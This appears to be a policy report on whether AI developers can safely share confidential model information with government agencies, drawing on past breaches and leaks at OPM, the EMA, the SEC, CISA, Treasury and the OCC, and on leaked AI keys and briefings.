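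The "roadmap" that the OPM hackers obtained suggests that agencies should worry about routine documents too. An AI agency might have a test plan that lists the evaluators, the address of the server that hosts the model and the steps for logging in. A spy could use the plan to work out whose password to steal, even if a rival company would learn little from it about how to build a better model. Officials may also guard it less carefully than the test results.

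A foreign intelligence service with the stolen OPM records could check whether an official who handles AI secrets had large debts, relatives abroad or an embarrassing medical history. It could then offer money, make threats or pose as an old colleague in a convincing email. Someone who applied for a clearance at 30 in 2014 would be 42 in 2026, perhaps senior enough to see the most sensitive material. Younger officials who applied after the theft would not be in the files, so the records are slowly becoming less useful.

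Some of this danger would remain even if developers shared nothing with the government. AI companies employ former officials, whose files may also be in the OPM data, and a spy could approach them while they work on the model itself. Withholding information from CAISI would have a real but limited benefit. China would still have the files, but fewer of the people in them would know AI secrets.

A developer that shares files voluntarily can ask an agency for its recent audits, find out which other agencies will host the data, and refuse to share until the agency fixes the worst problems. OPM's victims did not have that choice, because anyone who wanted a clearance had to fill in the form and accept whatever security OPM provided. OPM's inspector general had reported the agency's problems for seven years before the theft, so a careful developer would have had plenty of warning. If Congress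 makes disclosure compulsory, developers will no longer be able to refuse on security grounds unless the law includes security conditions.

After a theft, a developer could easily end up in the same position as OPM's victims. The agency might take months to learn that the developer's files were among those stolen, and if its logs were poor, it might never know. The developer would then have to assume that a competitor had everything it had submitted.

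OPM held personal data, so the theft is only indirect evidence of how agencies treat companies' secrets. Hackers have also taken such secrets from regulators. Other agencies were careless at the time too. Chaffetz told the hearing that the Postal Service, the State Department, the Internal Revenue Service, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the White House had all been breached in the previous year.

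### The campaign disclosed in August 2026

On August 26, 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized internet domains belonging to QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. Its statement described the Senate, the Federal Reserve, NASA and other government bodies as victims. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* reported that the tools had helped hackers breach multiple agencies. Two days later the department edited the statement to describe them as "among the targets", according to *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese* (Vicens and Satter, 2026). The correction matters here because a list of targets shows which agencies hackers want to get into without showing whether they can.

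QTFY is the work of Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a company founded in 2018 that does business with units of China's Ministry of State Security. Some of its hackers used to serve in the Chinese military. They also bought and sold hacking tools, including access to already breached networks, according to *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force. A stolen login to an AI agency could therefore end up with a buyer who had nothing to do with the theft.

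The group had two main tools. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable equipment and tried to break in automatically, using a library of more than 200 known attacks. On one day in 2024 it processed over two million tasks. QTRouter hid where the attacks came from by sending the traffic through rented servers, commercial proxy services and hacked devices such as home routers and security cameras. An attack from China could appear to come from a house near the target.

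The FBI, NSA and CNMF published a timeline of the group's activity from May 2018 to June 2026. The Bureau, a Canadian news outlet, adds details from the FBI's sworn affidavit, such as why the attempts on NASA failed. Together they give this picture for federal bodies:

| Date | Target | What the hackers tried | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Department of Energy | Scanning for weaknesses | Failed |
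| August 2019 | NASA | A known flaw in remote-access equipment | Failed, because NASA had already installed the patch |
| August 2019 | Justice Department and Federal Reserve | The same flaw | Undisclosed |
| March 2020 | Department of Health and Human Services | Scanning for weaknesses | Failed |
| September 2024 | Three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and another health agency | Previously unknown flaws in a network appliance made by Ivanti | Hackers got in; losses undisclosed |
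| March 2026 | Senate | Scanning for weaknesses | Failed |

NASA carried out basic maintenance in time, which OPM had failed to do in 2014, so a state-sponsored group that tried a well-known attack failed. NIH and the Energy laboratories had a harder problem because the hackers used flaws that the manufacturer had not yet fixed. Even an agency that installed every patch on the day it came out would have been vulnerable. To limit the damage, an agency would have needed to keep important files on a part of the network that the hackers couldn't reach from the hacked appliance.

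Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner after they become public. In May 2024 QTFY exploited a flaw in Check Point security equipment only days after its disclosure, so an agency that took a month to install patches would have been too late. The group took data from more than 300 organisations around the world, including US defence contractors, financial institutions and universities.

The hackers in that theft took server settings and information about user accounts, according to The Bureau. Like the "roadmap" that hackers took from OPM, this data is probably useful mainly for another break-in. The US agencies haven't disclosed what, if anything, the hackers took from the Energy laboratories or NIH. They also haven't named the three laboratories. How serious the intrusion was depends heavily on which laboratories were breached, because some of the department's laboratories design nuclear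 weapons and others mostly study physics or energy.

The affidavit does not identify any senators or committees as targets, and the Justice Department did not respond when The Record asked about the case. The FBI said that QTFY had customers outside the Chinese government but did not name them. If one of them was a technology company, it could have bought a rival's stolen AI files directly from the group, though nothing public suggests that it did.

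The Justice Department said that seizing the domains had disabled both tools, because the hackers had written the addresses into the software. The hackers had paid $85.70 to register one domain and $43.83 for another, so replacing them would be cheap, but they would also have to rewrite their tools. According to The Bureau, the FBI had been investigating since the attempts on NASA in 2019, seven years before the system was shut down.

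### Are civilian agencies safer now?

Civilian agencies are probably better protected against the simple attack that worked on OPM. The committee recommended in 2016 that agencies move towards "zero trust", in which a network keeps checking who a user is and what that user may see, even after login. In May 2021 President Biden ordered civilian agencies to plan for zero trust and to adopt multi-factor authentication and encryption. Some agencies may not have complied, but any that did would be much harder to enter with one stolen password.

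Detection may also have improved. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft tied to China read email at the State Department and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Their victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The State Department spotted the intrusion in its logs about a month after it began, whereas OPM had taken eleven months to notice its intruder. But multi-factor authentication could not have kept the hackers out, because they had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge proof that they had already logged in. An agency can now handle its own security fairly well and still lose files because of a mistake at a company that hosts them.

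QTFY's record is also mixed, and it's a poor guide to the average agency's security. The US agencies describe their timeline as a sample, and it covers only the activity that investigators discovered from one group. The failures on the timeline are mostly automated scans, which are the easiest attacks to stop. A spy who wanted one AI company's test results would probably target the account of a particular person at the agency, as the OPM intruder did with the contractor. QTFY's failed scan of the Senate is weak evidence of how well the Senate, or any other office, would withstand a targeted attack.

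The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put federal information security on its high-risk list in 1997, and cybersecurity was still on the list in 2025. This is evidence that agencies have not solved the problem. But the entry covers the whole government as well as private infrastructure such as power grids, so one agency can improve a great deal while the entry stays on the list.

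The most useful evidence for a developer deciding whether to send CAISI a file would be a recent audit of the systems that would hold it. The audit should check whether evaluators need more than a password to log in, how quickly staff install patches, and whether the logs would show which files a thief had copied. OPM failed on the password and the logs, and both are fairly cheap to fix. It is much harder to protect a file from a state that can exploit an unknown flaw, as NIH and the Energy laboratories found in 2024. Intelligence agencies have been hit too, with intrusions recently reported at the CIA and FBI. A developer should therefore expect a well-run civilian agency to stop most criminals and many spies, but shouldn't send it anything the developer couldn't tolerate losing to a determined foreign state.

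## Have companies' confidential filings been stolen from regulators?

Yes. In 2016 hackers copied unpublished earnings reports from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in 2020 others copied documents about COVID-19 vaccines from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Intruders have since got into at least three more agencies that hold companies' files, although it's less clear what they took. These cases resemble AI disclosure more closely than the OPM hack does, because companies had given the agencies much of the material in confidence.

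| Agency | What companies had given it | How long the intruder had access | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Test versions of official filings, some with real unpublished earnings | May to October 2016 | Thousands of test filings |
| EMA | Vaccine makers' applications for approval | More than a month in 2020, according to press reports | Some application documents and staff emails, part of which later appeared online |
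| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Chemical plants' security plans and data for vetting staff | January 23–26, 2024 | None proved, but the files were within the intruder's reach |
| Treasury Department | Bank reports of suspicious activity and company ownership records, among much else | Unclear; a supplier raised the alarm on December 8, 2024 | Access to staff computers; no proof that company filings were among the losses |
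| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Information about banks' finances | About 21 months, until February 2025 | Emails and attachments from staff accounts |

### Vaccine documents at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the European Union. Companies that want approval must send it detailed data on how they tested the product and how they make it, including data they would never show a competitor. In December 2020, while reviewing the vaccine from Pfizer and its partner BioNTech, the EMA told BioNTech that an intruder had accessed part of the companies' submission on an EMA server. The attack did not breach either company's systems, according to BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020). *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) reports that Moderna acknowledged the intruder had also accessed documents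 about its vaccine.

In *Mikko Hyppönen comment*, Hypponen (2020), then chief research officer at the security company F-Secure, argued that BioNTech could defend its research on its own systems but could do nothing to protect it once it was on a government's. Many AI companies would draw the same conclusion. He was right about research held by governments, but his claim about BioNTech's own systems is harder to support, because security services and Microsoft had both warned in 2020 that state-backed hackers were attacking vaccine developers directly. BioNTech's systems were not part of this breach, but that doesn't prove they would have withstood the same hackers.

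Sources close to the investigation told the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant how the hackers got in. The steps were as follows, according to CCDCOE's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, a summary of press reports by a NATO-accredited research centre:

1. The hackers emailed selected EMA employees, posing as their colleagues.
2. Some employees took the bait, which installed malware that let the hackers read email traffic.
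3. In that traffic the hackers found a file meant for a new user. It contained a token, which links an employee's device to the second step of the login.
4. They linked the token to a device of their own and logged in for more than a month.

The EMA discovered the hack when it noticed a staff member's account logging in at unusual times, according to DutchNews.nl's *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020). The agency required a second login step, which OPM lacked in 2014, but apparently sent out the codes for it by email. A developer that asks whether an AI agency's evaluators need more than a password to log in should also ask how the agency gives new staff their codes.

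It remains uncertain who hacked the EMA. According to Gizmodo's *Chinese and Russian Hackers Reportedly Stole Vaccine Data from European Drug Regulator*, De Volkskrant's sources blamed Russia and also described a separate Chinese intrusion through a German university earlier in 2020. The EMA declined to comment on either claim. The sources said the Russian hackers were mostly interested in which countries were buying the vaccine and how much, rather than in the vaccine itself. If so, they wanted information that the companies' scientists might not have thought to protect. A spy at an AI agency might likewise care more about who will get a model first than about how it works.

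In January 2021 some of the documents appeared online. The EMA first said that the thieves had "manipulated" some of the correspondence. Ten days later it said that the individual emails were authentic, but that the thieves had combined messages from different users and added titles. That is closer to misleading editing than to forgery. The investigative outlet Follow the Money criticised the agency for refusing to show evidence of the manipulation. The EMA cited the police investigation as its reason for refusing.

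The leak revealed a manufacturing problem with Pfizer's vaccine, which works by delivering mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions to the body's cells. The mRNA has to be intact to work well. On November 23, 2020, a senior EMA official wrote that about 78% of the mRNA had been intact in the clinical trial batches, but only about 55% in the batches proposed for sale. *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an article in the medical journal The BMJ, reports that the agency filed two "major objections" with Pfizer. According to an email two days later, the latest batches were back to 70–75%, and the EMA authorised the vaccine on December 21.

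A rival mRNA company could learn from these emails how much trouble Pfizer had scaling up production. Regulators in Europe, the US and Canada refused to tell The BMJ what percentage they considered acceptable, saying it was commercially confidential. There is no sign that a rival benefited, though, and the leak had some public value because it let doctors and researchers discuss a weakness common to all mRNA vaccines.

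The larger danger was that people would read the regulators' worries without learning that the manufacturer had dealt with them. *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, an early 2021 analysis for the Dutch health ministry (Ministerie van VWS), reports that about 20 documents totalling 900 pages became public. The analyst found that the leak had so far done little to Dutch trust in vaccines and that willingness to get vaccinated was rising, but warned that the thieves might be holding back more documents for a better moment. *Reports of Batch-Dependent Suspected Adverse Events of the BNT162b2 mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine*, a 2024 study of reported side effects, still cites the leaked files.

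An AI evaluation could leak in the same way. An evaluator might say in an email on Monday that a model seems able to design a pathogen, and in another on Thursday that the test was faulty. If only Monday's email leaked, the developer would have to either leave it unanswered or publish more of the evaluation, which might be dangerous.

The EMA's vaccine reviews stayed on schedule despite the breach. In its 2021 annual report, the EMA says the breach affected only one IT application and a limited number of outside companies' documents. The agency brought in a security firm, strengthened its systems and began work on a three-year security plan. Its insurance repaid everything it had spent on the attack, but did not cover any loss to the companies whose documents the hackers took.

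Other EU bodies had similar weaknesses. The European Court of Auditors' *EU bodies must step up their cybersecurity preparedness* (2022) reports that their preparedness varied and, overall, did not match the threat. It also warns that the bodies are so closely connected that a weakness in one can expose the others. That finding is more than four years old, but it gives developers a reason to ask the EU AI Office about the networks it shares as well as its own.

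### Earnings reports at the Securities and Exchange Commission

American companies file their financial reports through an SEC system called EDGAR. Before the official filing, a company can submit a test version to check that EDGAR will process it correctly. Some companies put their real quarterly earnings in these test files before announcing them.

The SEC (2019) alleges that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got around the login controls of its EDGAR filing system in 2016 and passed test filings to traders in the US, Ukraine and Russia. It alleges that the traders used them to trade ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October, making at least $4.1 million, or about $26,000 per announcement. The hackers copied thousands of test filings to a server in Lithuania, according to the Secret Service (2019). Prosecutors charged Ieremenko and another Ukrainian, Artem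 Radchenko, in a 16-count indictment (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*).

The secrets in these files were valuable only for the short time between the theft and the announcement, but that was long enough to trade on them. The main victims were probably the investors on the other side of the trades, not the companies that had filed the reports. Some AI secrets could be misused in the same way. A thief who learned that a model from Google or Microsoft had failed a government review could bet against the company's shares without understanding anything about AI.

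Before turning to EDGAR, Ieremenko allegedly helped steal press releases about hundreds of companies from three newswires, which distribute them to the media. The same kind of information was therefore vulnerable at private firms as well as at the regulator. Better security at the SEC alone might have sent the thieves back to the newswires.

The SEC was slow to understand what it had lost. According to its first public statement, quoted by the law firm Hunton, it patched the software flaw promptly after discovering it. But its chairman, Jay Clayton, learned only in 2017 that the intrusion might have led to illegal trading. Clayton (2017) told the Senate Banking Committee that an internal review and an enforcement investigation had uncovered this. Piwowar (2017), an SEC commissioner, said in *Statement on Cybersecurity* that he first heard of the intrusion that year. The SEC then had to correct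 its claim that the hackers had not obtained personal information.

For an AI developer, this delay may matter more than the original flaw. An agency could fix a hole in its system within a day and close the incident without checking whether intruders had already taken files. A developer that knew about the theft could change its plans, replace passwords or fix a weakness described in the files. To have that chance, it would need the agency to agree to report any intrusion into a system that holds its files, even without evidence of theft.

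After the breach, the SEC reviewed EDGAR's security, the kinds of data it kept and its procedures for reporting incidents to senior officials, according to The Hedge Fund Journal. The companies could have reduced the damage more easily by using made-up figures in their test filings, since a test only has to show that the system works. AI developers can take similar precautions, such as sending a blank report first to check CAISI's upload system.

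### Chemical plants' security plans and Treasury's files

CISA, which is unrelated to CAISI, helps to protect the country's computer networks and infrastructure. It used an online tool to collect information from facilities with chemicals that terrorists could use. In January 2024 an intruder had access to the tool for up to three days. In a letter, CISA (2024) told companies that the intruder might have seen surveys of the facilities, vulnerability assessments, security plans, user accounts and information submitted for vetting staff. CISA sent a second letter to warn the people whose personal data the companies had submitted.

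The intruder got in through an Ivanti appliance, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Notification of Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Cybersecurity Intrusion*. Part of CISA's main job is to warn others about flaws in such equipment, so security expertise doesn't guarantee that an agency will keep its own files safe.

CISA found no evidence that the intruder copied anything out of the system. The intruder may have taken nothing, or may have read the plans on screen or copied them without leaving a trace. Chemical plant operators have to prepare for the possibility that their plans were exposed, because fences, cameras and guard posts are expensive to rearrange.

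The law behind the programme had expired in July 2023, six months before the breach, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft*. CISA could no longer use the tool to enforce the programme's rules, but it still held the old files. The EU AI Act's deletion rule is supposed to prevent this kind of risk. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so it could also lose its role while it still holds developers' files. A developer should agree with CAISI in advance on what happens to them.

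CISA also gave no quick warning. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* reports that CISA took two systems offline after the attack, which became public in March. The letters to companies and individuals are dated June 20, almost five months after the intrusion.

These files show how a theft from an agency can help someone attack the company that submitted them. If a developer tells the government how it protects its model weights and monitors its staff, a thief could use that description to plan a break-in at the developer. An agency can often judge a developer's security from test results, without keeping a map of the developer's network or the names of employees who can access the weights.

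Treasury's breach began with BeyondTrust, a supplier of software for remote technical support. On December 8, 2024, BeyondTrust told the department that an intruder had obtained a key that secured the service, according to Treasury's letter to senators (Treasury Department, 2024). Treasury blamed a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state. It took the service offline and said it had no evidence that the hackers still had access (Fortune, 2024).

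The hackers got into the computers of senior Treasury leaders, according to Fortune's *Computers of senior US Treasury leaders accessed in hack* (2025), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. They also got into the office that imposes economic sanctions, according to a Washington Post report cited by Government Executive (2025). Two senior Republicans in Congress wrote to the department that the breach alarmed them because it held tax information, records of who owns companies and reports of suspicious financial activity. Their letter isn't evidence that the hackers took any of those records.

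The press also reported, again citing unnamed officials, an intrusion into the office that supports the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). CFIUS decides whether foreign investments in American companies threaten national security, and companies send it confidential details of their technology, customers and owners. A theft of its files would closely resemble a theft of AI companies' reports. But the case is weak evidence, because there is no official confirmation and no account of what the hackers took.

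### Banks' emails, and what the banks did next

The OCC supervises more than 1,000 American banks. Its examiners need to know about a bank's problems before the public does, and some of those problems could start a run on the bank if they became known. Much of this information was in the examiners' email.

The OCC (2025) told Congress that it learned on February 11, 2025 of unusual activity between an administrative account and its employees' mailboxes, and confirmed the next day that the activity was unauthorised. In a letter to banks' chief executives, it said the intruder had used a service account, a type normally used by software rather than a person. Because the account had administrative privileges, the intruder could read other people's emails and attachments without stealing their passwords. In April the OCC was still working out how much highly sensitive information about banks'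 finances the intruder had seen.

According to S&P Global, the intruder had been inside the OCC's email system since May 2023, and the OCC found out only because Microsoft alerted it. Finextra reports that the intrusion began in June 2023 and involved more than 150,000 emails from over 100 accounts. By either date, the intruder stayed almost twice as long as the one who copied OPM's background checks. The State Department's quick detection in 2023 was not typical of the whole government.

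Several large banks responded by limiting what they sent to the OCC electronically. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) paused electronic sharing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). Reports about Bank of America differ. Banking Dive, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists it among the banks that paused, while Bursztynsky, in *Major U.S. banks pause data sharing with this federal bureau*, cites a Bloomberg report that it was moving to more secure electronic channels. It may have done both. A source told Banking Dive that Citi changed nothing because it did not normally send such sensitive information by email.

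The banks feared that hackers could use the stolen emails to attack them or extort money. Advisers told S&P Global that the alternatives included paper and flash drives, but that these were less efficient. Neither is completely safe, since people can lose them, but a hacker in another country can't steal paper documents remotely.

The reports describe a handful of banks, out of more than a thousand, pausing one way of sending information to the OCC rather than refusing to provide it. They come mostly from unnamed sources in the first weeks after the news. A former OCC enforcement official called the banks' response a fundamental challenge to the agency's authority to examine them, according to GRC Report's *OCC Email Breach Prompts JPMorgan & BNY Mellon to Curb Data Sharing*, but that may be too strong. We would need evidence from later examinations to know whether the OCC missed anything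 because of the pause.

Slower sharing could still do a lot of damage in AI, where reviews are short. If officials had 30 days' early access to a model and had to wait three days for a courier with each follow-up question to the developer, they could ask only ten questions one after another. They might then stop asking about anything that didn't look serious at first.

A developer could also stop sharing altogether, which a bank can't. Drug companies kept submitting vaccine data to the EMA after it was hacked. CureVac's vaccine was under review by February 2021, and the agency began evaluating Novavax's application for authorisation that November. The companies had little choice, because they needed approval to sell vaccines in the EU. A developer that left CAISI's voluntary testing might worry about annoying the administration, but it would not automatically lose the right to sell its models.

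If CAISI lost one developer's files, the others might leave too. Officials would then know less about all the leading models, including those whose developers had lost nothing. People who want more disclosure therefore have good reason to care about the agency's security as much as the companies do.

Some reductions in sharing would be healthy, though. Citi had less to change after the breach because it had already been careful, and its examiners presumably still got what they needed. A developer benefits most from moving sensitive files out of email, or letting officials read them without keeping a copy, if it does so before a theft. Later changes can't protect messages an intruder already has, which in this breach covered 21 months.

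The OCC later reorganised, giving its technology and security leaders a place among its top executives, according to The National CIO Review's *Banks Pull Back After OCC Hack, Now the Regulator Is Rethinking Security*. That could help them get money and attention, which OPM's security staff had lacked. But an administrator's account that can open every mailbox is a technical problem, and reorganising won't fix it unless someone also limits what such accounts can do.

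### How often does this happen?

The five cases prove that thieves can and do get companies' confidential material from regulators. They don't show how often. To estimate the risk for a typical agency, one would need to know how many agencies hold comparable files and what share of thefts anyone discovers:

yearly risk per agency = known thefts ÷ (share of thefts discovered × number of agencies × number of years)

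The five cases aren't enough to estimate an agency's risk of theft, which also depends on how many agencies held such files and how many thefts went undiscovered. Two sets of invented assumptions show how widely the estimate could vary. Both treat all five cases as thefts, and as the only known ones from 2016 to 2025. If 200 agencies held such files and every theft was discovered, there were five thefts in 2,000 agency-years, or a risk of 0.25% a year. If only ten agencies held them and three-quarters of thefts went undiscovered, there were 20 thefts in 100 agency-years, or 20% a year. Over five years, an agency's chance of at least one theft would be about 1% under the first set of assumptions and 67% under the second.

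The count of five is uncertain because it includes only prominent cases, and in two of them, CISA and Treasury, the intruder may not have taken any company's filings. Filings that agencies kept safe don't make the news, and nobody publishes a list of them. The EMA, for example, has handled many other companies' applications without a known theft.

Espionage is especially likely to be missing from such a count. The SEC's investigators could link the EDGAR hack to the traders because the traders had all bet on the same kind of stolen information, and the EMA's stolen documents appeared on the internet. A foreign laboratory that used a stolen AI test report to choose its next experiment would make no suspicious trades and publish nothing. Treasury and the OCC each learned of the intrusion into its systems from a supplier, and without that warning the intruders might have stayed much longer.

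US agencies must notify Congress of major security incidents, as both Treasury and the OCC did. This makes their breaches easier to find than those of organisations that don't have to report them, so a long list of hacked agencies is partly a sign that the reporting rules work.

The average would be a poor guide to an AI agency's risk because hackers choose their targets. The EMA's intruders went mainly for data on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments while governments were competing for them. An agency with test results for an unreleased frontier model would also hold information that others want badly, so its risk is probably well above that of a regulator whose files few people want. The risk would also change with what the agency holds. For example, the agency would become a much more attractive target after receiving a report on a new way to break encryption.

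## How does information get out of government without a hack?

An official with authorized access to a company's secrets may post a password online by accident, copy files for their own purposes, or describe a confidential plan to a reporter. An agency may also pass material to a contractor, a legislature or an allied government that guards it less carefully. The best evidence that officials can keep a secret about AI comes from 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in encryption. News of the weaknesses eventually got out, but no one has published the method for exploiting them.

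### A key to xAI's models

On July 13, 2025, Marko Elez uploaded a short program to GitHub, a code-sharing website. Elez worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk had led. The program contained a private key for xAI, Musk's AI company. The key worked like a password, so anyone who copied it could send questions to xAI's models. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site run by the reporter Brian Krebs, found that the key gave access to at least 52 models. The newest was a version of Grok 4 that xAI had created four days before the upload.

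It's unclear how many of the 52 models were secret. AI Frontiers' commentary calls them internal models, and CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* describes them as under development, but KrebsOnSecurity wrote only that xAI used them. A rival with the key could have used the models' answers for distillation, but nothing suggests that the key gave access to the weights.

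GitGuardian, a security company that constantly scans public code for exposed keys, found this one. Philippe Caturegli, the founder of a security consultancy, then emailed Elez, and the code soon disappeared from GitHub. The key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its story on July 14, so it was usable for at least a day and possibly much longer.

Taking down the code did not stop people who had already copied the key from using it. Only xAI could stop them, by cancelling the key, but GitGuardian sends its automatic alerts to the user who posted it. A developer that gives officials a key to an unreleased model should therefore itself search online for that key and set it to expire soon after the test ends.

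This case is weaker evidence against government testing than it looks, because KrebsOnSecurity did not establish whether the key came from Elez's government work or from his earlier jobs at several of Musk's companies. If Elez had kept it from an old job, xAI was partly at fault for leaving it active. AI Frontiers' commentary lists the exposure among "internal slip-ups", along with one at DeepSeek.

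In May 2025 KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that someone had left another xAI key on GitHub for two months. The key gave access to models apparently made to work with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. This earlier exposure is just as hard to classify, because the site first described the person as an xAI employee and then, in July, as a DOGE employee.

Still, the July exposure raises the question of how carefully the government chose whom to trust. Elez had access to sensitive databases at the Treasury, the Social Security Administration, and the justice and homeland security departments. While at the Treasury, he had also sent unencrypted personal information, against the department's policy. An agency that tests AI could check people's records first and give its keys only to those with better ones.

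### Insiders and stolen tools

Software that searches GitHub won't catch someone who deliberately copies files and keeps them private. In April 2025 a whistleblower at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, alleged that DOGE staff had taken gigabytes of data from the agency's sensitive case files. The whistleblower also said that DOGE accounts at the agency had downloaded three code packages. One closely resembled a program that a DOGE employee had published in January, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Tag Archives* (2025), a list of the site's stories. The resemblance supports the claim about who used the accounts, but it doesn't prove that anyone took the case files.

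If the allegation is true, a second login step would not have helped, because the agency had created the accounts for DOGE. To stop an insider, an agency has to limit how much each person can copy and have someone else review unusual downloads. This would be harder for an AI agency than for the labour board, because evaluators can remember algorithmic insights without copying anything.

The best-known loss of secret tools involves the NSA. By the usual account, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the agency's hacking tools in 2016 and 2017, and criminals or spies reused them in WannaCry, a ransomware attack that locked victims' files and demanded payment. How to prevent a repeat depends largely on whether the group got the tools from an insider or by hacking, but the public still doesn't know which it was.

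The victims of WannaCry had not given the NSA anything, and most could not have known that the tools existed. The closest equivalent at an AI agency would be a list of unpatched flaws that a model had found. If a thief published that list, criminals anywhere could immediately use it against people who had never heard of the model, whereas a published training method would mainly hurt one company and be usable by only a few others.

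### Briefings to the press

On August 4, 2026, White House staff met AI companies to go over the new framework for reviewing models before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three sources who said that only the companies taking part would get the details. But Axios' *Scoop* published the main terms the same day, including that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

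The sources were people "briefed on meetings", so they may have worked for the companies rather than the government. Staff from the chipmaker Nvidia, for example, attended the meetings. An official might have talked to show that the review would be secure, while a company might have talked to draw attention to terms it disliked, such as the lack of a clear definition of a national security risk.

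The story did little obvious harm. It disclosed the government's rules but no company secrets, and it helped people who had been left out of the meetings, including companies that might one day have to follow those rules. A developer might still reasonably see it as a warning, because the framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, insider risk and nondisclosure, and someone described it to reporters within hours.

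Press leaks threaten launch plans and test results more than they threaten algorithmic insights, because reporters mostly want facts they can explain in a sentence, such as that a model exists, has failed a test or will be late. VandeHei, for example, reported that the administration had rejected some models, though he did not name them. Reporters would have much less use for forty pages on how a company trained a model.

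People also talk to the press because they disagree with a policy. In December two people told Reuters that the NSA was considering new restrictions on using AI for cryptography, the mathematics behind encryption. The NSA had already shared its proposals with AI companies. One source complained that a pause in this work had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story. An agency can reduce such leaks by giving people who object a way to be heard inside the government, but it can't expect to prevent them all when the people affected work for several competing companies.

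### Contractors, other agencies, legislatures and allies

In November 2025, an employee of Nightwing, a contractor for the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, created a public GitHub folder named "Private-CISA". When the security company GitGuardian found it in May 2026, the folder contained passwords for dozens of CISA's internal systems and administrator keys to three of its cloud accounts. GitHub normally blocks users from publishing keys in public folders, but the employee had turned that protection off.

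Caturegli confirmed that the cloud keys worked and thought the contractor had probably used the folder to move files between a work laptop and a home computer. The folder also contained passwords to the store of code from which CISA builds its software, so an intruder could have not only read CISA's files but also added a backdoor that CISA would then have installed.

The folder went offline soon after KrebsOnSecurity (2026) and Caturegli alerted CISA, but the cloud keys kept working for another 48 hours. A week after GitGuardian raised the alarm, CISA was still trying to cancel some of the passwords, according to a follow-up by KrebsOnSecurity (2026). In its own report on the leak, CISA partly blamed the complexity of its systems and their connections to others, according to a July story by KrebsOnSecurity (2026). CISA said it had seen no sign that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

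Better training would probably not have prevented this. The folder also contained the contractor's certificates from about a dozen security courses, as Krebs noted in a comment under the first story. A rule that the contractor could not switch off might have worked better. A larger staff at CISA probably would not have stopped one person from copying passwords to a website, though the agency's loss of nearly a third of its staff since the start of 2025 may have slowed its response.

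The CISA folder exposed the agency's own secrets, but a developer's files would be vulnerable to the same mistake if a contractor ran the system that held them. The developer may never have heard of the contractor, so it would not know to ask about its security.

Other agencies are the next most likely recipients. According to Axios, officials from several parts of the administration will take part in reviews under the White House framework. That makes sense, since a model might help with both hacking and bioweapons, and no single office knows enough about both. But a developer that has checked one agency's security may find that its test results are also in the email of several other agencies. It should ask for a list of recipients before it sends anything.

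Legislatures are harder to restrict. Lawmakers in both houses of Congress demanded answers from CISA after the leak, and they could ask CAISI for its test results in the same way. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a member could read a company's secret aloud there without being charged. Congress has no regular role in testing models, so its members have probably seen little of this material.

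Allies also decide for themselves what to say once they have the information. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the encryption findings. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, then told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat. The centre also said that the discovery concerned algorithms currently in use, a fact the US government had already announced. This looks more like a coordinated message than a leak, but if Whitehouse had named the algorithm, the NSA could not have made the name secret again.

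### How the encryption findings stayed secret

The companies and the government kept these findings secret from competitors, customers and the press for weeks, perhaps months. News outlets uncovered parts of the story shortly before and after the government's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | AI companies and the administration began private talks about progress on encryption | Nothing |
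| October | Anthropic paused its cryptography research at the NSA's request | Nothing |
| November | Google brought similar research almost to a standstill | Rumours late in the month that AI could break widely used encryption |
| November 30 | The Information reported OpenAI's pause; Anthropic announced a different, impractical attack on two newer standards | That OpenAI had stopped some work on possible breakthroughs |
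| December 2 | The NSA told operators of national security systems to move to newer encryption immediately | That AI companies had found weaknesses, but not which companies or algorithms |
| December 3 | The Financial Times reported the labs' role, and the New York Times reported that the NSA was behind the pauses | Which companies were involved |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement | Official confirmation, without the method |
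| December 6 | Axios reported the private talks, and Reuters reported Google's pause | How long the talks had lasted |

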